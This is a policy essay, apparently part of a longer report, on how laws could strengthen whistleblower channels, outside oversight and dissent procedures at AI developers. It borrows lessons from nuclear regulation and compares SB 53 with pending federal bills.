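A law can require AI developers to have internal channels for raising concerns without requiring them to hold a license. SB 53 and the EU's Whistleblower Directive already require such channels, so the remaining question is what a stronger law would add.

A requirement for AI developers could start with who runs the channel for employee concerns. Ganz and Koch recommend making it independent of both executives and the company's legal team, preferably under the board, with an option to report to the board directly. The Watts Bar case is one reason to keep the lawyers out, since the Union of Concerned Scientists traced the softened wording there to the Tennessee Valley Authority's (TVA) lawyers.

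A more useful addition would be an equivalent of the operability review, in which a nuclear plant decides whether equipment can still perform its function. The plant does this before it works out who stopped a test and why. SB 53 has nothing similar, so a company could investigate the evaluator's report conscientiously for two months and release the model in the meantime. A statute could require a qualified person outside the project to decide within, say, three business days whether the release should go ahead, and to send the reasons to the board. This person would need only the number of tasks completed, not the evaluator's name. They might not need the power to stop the release, since executives would find it awkward to overrule a written "no" that the directors had already read.

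The law could also open the reporting channel to contractors and to employees outside risk management, and extend SB 53's existing penalties to companies that fail to run the channel properly. An inspector could check compliance with all of these requirements by reviewing documents.

Lawmakers would have to decide how big a company must be for the rules to apply. The July 2026 version of the FRONTIER Act, one of the main federal bills, sorted developers into tiers by how much they and their affiliates had spent on AI development over the previous 36 months, according to the Office of Rep. Lori Trahan (2026). Spending is a sensible measure because a company with little revenue and a very large computing budget can build a dangerous model but would fall below SB 53's $500 million revenue threshold.

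### A government office for allegations

An allegation office needs authority to receive confidential information, demand an answer from the company and check it. California's attorney general can receive reports, and the EU's AI Office can do more, but no US federal office has this job.

LawAI's *How to design AI whistleblower legislation*, written while SB 53 was still a bill, recommends that any federal AI whistleblower law create a formal reporting process, such as a hotline or a designated office. Congress has done this before in laws such as the Federal Railroad Safety Act and the Surface Transportation Assistance Act, which direct an agency to write regulations for receiving reports of security problems. With a single well-known office, the evaluator would not have to guess which agency might understand a bioweapons test.

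The office would also need staff who understand the technology. Ganz and Koch want agencies that receive AI reports to have technical experts available, acknowledge each report by a deadline, and publish figures on outcomes and processing times. The EU's three-month limit for feedback is too long when a model is due for release in two weeks, so the statute should also copy the NRC's exception for overriding safety issues, which lets managers act immediately.

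Congress could put the office that receives reports in the Commerce Department's AI testing center, which already has technical staff. The center is supposed to be an independent division of the department, but according to PBS News' *AP sources* (2026), its officials were recently asked to report informally to a White House office. An evaluator would reasonably wonder who else might read their report, particularly if their employer was on good or bad terms with the administration. A statute could limit disclosure to a short list of reasons, as the NRC's manual does, and make unauthorized disclosure an offense. Congress could also put the office elsewhere, but it would then need to borrow the center's staff.

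### Inspections and surveys

To find out whether employees are afraid to raise concerns, an inspector needs to talk to them without their managers present. The NRC can do this at any plant it licenses. SB 53 doesn't give anyone the right to interview a developer's staff, and the European Commission's powers mainly cover documents and models.

External audits may be the quickest way to apply part of the nuclear regime to AI developers. *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to 'monitor model safety'* (Stan, 2026) reports that SpaceX, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and Anthropic have agreed to hire external auditors and form internal teams to monitor model safety by December 31, 2026. By January 31 they are to have minimum internal standards for technical safety controls, and they aim to have an independent board committee meet to review compliance. These pledges are voluntary and set no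 date for the auditors to finish. A law requiring private staff interviews in every audit would add something close to the NRC's routine check of the work environment.

That check might work even better at an AI developer. At Saint Lucie, the NRC's routine sample of 12 people included nobody from operations, where employees were afraid to raise concerns. If 40 people at a developer test models for dangerous capabilities, an auditor could interview all of them for half an hour each in 20 hours, with no sampling error. The auditor would still need to sample researchers and product staff, since some of them may know about a shortened test.

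A legislature could also require every large developer to commission the same yearly survey. It should set the wording of the questions and require companies to publish the number of neutral answers, because the confusion over Davis-Besse's survey figures shows how easily people can misread a percentage on its own. Results for a team of five would expose individuals, so the survey firm would have to combine small teams, perhaps into groups of at least ten. The combined results could hide a frightened team among contented ones, so interviews would be needed to find such teams.

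### Outside oversight by order

The outside monitor is the hardest part to transfer, because the Millstone order worked at a plant that could not operate until the NRC was satisfied. Under SB 53, California's attorney general can seek up to $1 million for a violation, which a developer with $10 billion in annual revenue takes in within an hour. A company might accept an outside monitor to settle a lawsuit, but the attorney general would first need a strong case, and this evaluator's complaint might not be enough to build one.

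If Congress created a regulator that could block models, it could add the power to order oversight in a few clauses:

- The regulator may order oversight after confirmed retaliation or evidence of widespread fear.
- The regulator approves the overseer, who reports to it and the company at the same time.
- The overseer may not work for the company for a fixed period after the order ends.
- The order ends when the company's performance shows that it has corrected the problem.

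The first clause is deliberately broad because a finding of retaliation could take years. It also gives the regulator a lot of discretion, so the company should be able to challenge an order in court while the oversight goes ahead.

The time it takes to put an overseer in place would be a problem. At Millstone, almost nine months passed between the order and the NRC's approval of the oversight plan, and the reactors stayed shut throughout. An AI developer could release several models in that time. A regulator could shorten the wait by vetting a pool of overseers in advance, or it could hold back the next release until the overseer had started work, which would give the company a good reason to cooperate.

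### A right to dissent

The NRC's two dissent procedures protect its own staff, and the agency doesn't require plants to have anything similar. An AI regulator could adopt such procedures in an internal manual, without new legislation. The regulator would need them because its experts will often disagree about whether a model is dangerous.

A developer could use the non-concurrence procedure almost unchanged. Everyone who worked on a dangerous-capability test would either sign the report or attach an objection. An evaluator might write, "We ran 160 of 400 tasks and skipped the hardest ones. Finish the test or say this in the report." A senior person outside the project would have to answer in writing before the release, and the board would receive both documents. The NRC's new target for handling a non-concurrence is 11 to 15 business days. If a release were ten business days away, an answer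 on that schedule would come too late, so the company would need either a shorter deadline or a rule that the release waits for the answer.

A company that puts this procedure in its published framework would face a penalty under SB 53 for ignoring it. A legislature could instead require every large developer to follow the procedure. The evaluator would lose anonymity but gain proof that management knew about the objection, which would help in a retaliation case.

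### How much the differences between the industries matter

AI developers have no operating license to lose, which limits the penalties a regulator can threaten more than the requirements a legislature can impose. The EU's whistleblower directive, for example, requires ordinary companies with 50 or more workers to set up reporting channels. Ganz and Koch suggest fines set as a share of revenue, and criminal penalties for individual managers who retaliate. Companies would take these penalties seriously, but penalties alone did little to change Millstone's managers.

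A deeper difference is that AI has few settled technical standards. A nuclear worker can check a test result against a written limit, but two competent AI evaluators may disagree about whether 160 tasks are enough to test a model. The rules could therefore protect people who report dangers as well as violations. LawAI favors this approach and cites Illinois, whose whistleblower law protects employees who in good faith report a "substantial and specific danger" to public health or safety. LawAI adds that a narrower law could miss a model that gives excellent advice on conventional explosives, which may be very dangerous without fitting any kind of catastrophe the law lists.

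AI law could also adopt the nuclear rule that a licensee's records must be complete and accurate in all material respects. If the rule covered test reports, a company that planned 400 tasks but ran only 160 and skipped the hardest would have to disclose that. A regulator could enforce this without deciding how many tasks a good test needs. SB 53's ban on materially false statements about catastrophic risk partly serves this purpose, but a company can evade it more easily than a completeness rule by saying very little.

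Anonymity is hard to protect on small teams. If only five people tested whether a model could help someone build a bioweapon, and one of them argued against stopping the test early, colleagues will probably suspect that person of making any later complaint. The nuclear industry has the same problem to a lesser degree. The NRC publishes allegation counts for reactor sites but withholds them for small licensees because the numbers could identify someone. An AI regulator could likewise publish only combined totals for all developers. It could also request the full log of every dangerous-capability test before every release, so that a request for a particular log wouldn't reveal that anyone had complained.

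None of that helps much if the manager guesses who made the report. Ganz and Koch would therefore extend protection to anyone the employer believes is a whistleblower, which would cover the evaluator's four colleagues. They would also presume that any punishment within 90 days of a protected report is retaliation, an idea they take from a California law. This presumption would matter most in a tiny team, where the timing may be the only evidence. But it could also protect a poor performer who files a report just before a bad appraisal, so the employer needs a fair chance to rebut the presumption.

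Trade secrets are a more serious obstacle for AI developers than for power plants, whose competitors would learn little from a pump's test log. A 2016 federal law gives employees immunity for disclosing a trade secret in confidence to a government official or a lawyer, but only to report or investigate a suspected violation of law. The evaluator might lose that immunity if the shortened test was lawful and they had never suspected otherwise. LawAI warns that a law protecting every disclosure would let companies obtain rivals' secrets by hiring their staff, and that public disclosure of a dangerous capability could help others reproduce it. Extending the immunity to dangers reported confidentially to one designated office would address both these risks and the immunity's narrow scope. Ganz and Koch also do not recommend protecting public disclosures, because they consider such protection unprecedented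 in the United States.

The NRC's process may be too slow for the pace of AI releases. It allows 30 days for the first review meeting, and a retaliation investigation can take a year. Faster screening would help the evaluator, but some questions can't be settled in two weeks. A late finding is still useful if customers reach the model through the company's servers, because the company can withdraw or restrict it, but once the company publishes the weights, anyone can keep a copy. A law could reasonably bar a company from publishing weights while a report about dangerous capabilities is unresolved, but allow a hosted release to go ahead under closer monitoring.

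### What the federal bills would change

The three main bills in Congress would fill the two gaps in the evaluator's route, which are checking the test and blocking the release. Each bill would create a regulator in the Commerce Department with power to block dangerous models. The first two rows below come from Hashim and colleagues' comparison, and the last is an inference about the evaluator's case.

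| | FRONTIER Act (revised) | MONITOR Act | SAFE AI Act (draft) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who tests the models | Independent verification organizations | Independent verification organizations | Government evaluators inside the companies |
| Control over release | No binding federal safety standards, but the government can block a dangerous model | Government approval before release | Government safety standards, and the commerce secretary can block a model |
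| What the evaluator might gain | An outsider who may notice the missing tasks | A release that has to wait for approval | Someone in the building who could run the other 240 tasks |

The SAFE AI Act's embedded evaluators resemble the NRC's resident inspectors. Employees could get to know the evaluators and raise concerns in person. But the evaluators' main job would be to test models, whereas any NRC employee who receives an allegation has to pass it on. One more sentence in the bill could require the evaluators to forward employees' concerns to an allegation office.

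The same bill would apply before a company uses a model internally and before it releases one. This matters because a developer may use a model in its own research long before releasing it. The regulator could also limit how fast capabilities grow and require a specified level of human oversight. These powers would give it the kind of leverage the NRC had at Millstone. Rep. Sara Jacobs's office says the bill would also provide for civil penalties and emergency authority over models that pose a serious and immediate danger.

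The SAFE AI Act's emergency powers would start almost immediately, but most of the bill would take effect only after 18 months. A developer that released a major model every three months would have released six by then. The bill also has only one Republican sponsor so far.

The industry's position has been changing. In October 2026 *Politico* published a draft bill that Anthropic had been circulating to lawmakers. In *Anthropic's weak AI bill undermines its 'safety first' approach*, Hashim (2026) called it much weaker than the FRONTIER Act and argued that it might make a dangerous release legally harder to prevent than it is now. In November Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, published *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, which proposes mandatory risk assessments, outside testing, evaluators inside labs and government power to block risky training. Amodei also suggests waiting perhaps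 60 to 90 days before using a much stronger model to help build the next one. That wait would leave time for a 30-day allegation review, at least for concerns about using the model in AI research.

Employees' reports would still be necessary with government testers in place. Testers can rerun a test, but they may never learn that a manager ordered the hardest tasks to be put last. Ganz and Koch cite figures from other industries in which whistleblowers exposed 40% of fraud and internal audits 16.5%. These figures are only suggestive, because fraud is a different problem from a dangerous model and an embedded government tester is not an internal auditor. The bills' sponsors have concentrated on checking models, but a mandate to ask employees what went wrong would be easy to add.

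### A binding duty, an expectation or a voluntary program

A binding duty is easier to defend for AI than it was for nuclear plants in 1997. When the NRC withdrew its proposed rule, it already had resident inspectors, an allegation program and the power to issue orders. American AI employees have much less protection. The old objection that nobody can enforce an attitude still applies, so the law should require things an inspector can see, such as an independent office, a decision before release, staff interviews and published figures.

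The cost would be modest. TVA and its contractors closed about 18 concerns a year for every 1,000 workers. At that rate, a developer with 5,000 workers would have about 90 cases a year, enough work for three investigators if each handled 30. AI cases may take longer, but even ten investigators would be a small expense for a company of that size. The greater risk is that companies meet every requirement on paper and employees still don't trust the channel, as happened for years at Millstone.

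Lawmakers could instead adopt the NRC's approach, in which the regulator states an expectation and issues binding orders to companies that fall short. This avoids imposing one design on companies that work differently, and it reserves the most intrusive measures for companies with real problems. To find those problems, an AI regulator would have to rely on interviews much more than the NRC does. The NRC's comparison of allegation counts with the industry median would mean little with only half a dozen large developers, because two reports in a year could change the median. Congress would also have to give the regulator the power to issue orders.

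The best argument for voluntary programs is speed. The companies that signed the White House accord agreed in early December to hire auditors by the end of the month, while most of the SAFE AI Act would not take effect for 18 months. Nobody knows which kind of concerns program works best at an AI developer, and companies free to experiment may find out. Some voluntary promises also become enforceable once they are in a company's published framework. But the accord covers only six companies. Companies also decide what to promise, and they have the least reason to keep an informal promise when a concern threatens a release date.

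These options could be adopted in stages. California could add deadlines, independence requirements and penalties to SB 53's reporting channel now, since none of the three federal bills would override stronger state laws. It could then revise the details using the first audits and annual reports. Orders requiring outside oversight would come later, if Congress creates a regulator that can delay a release.
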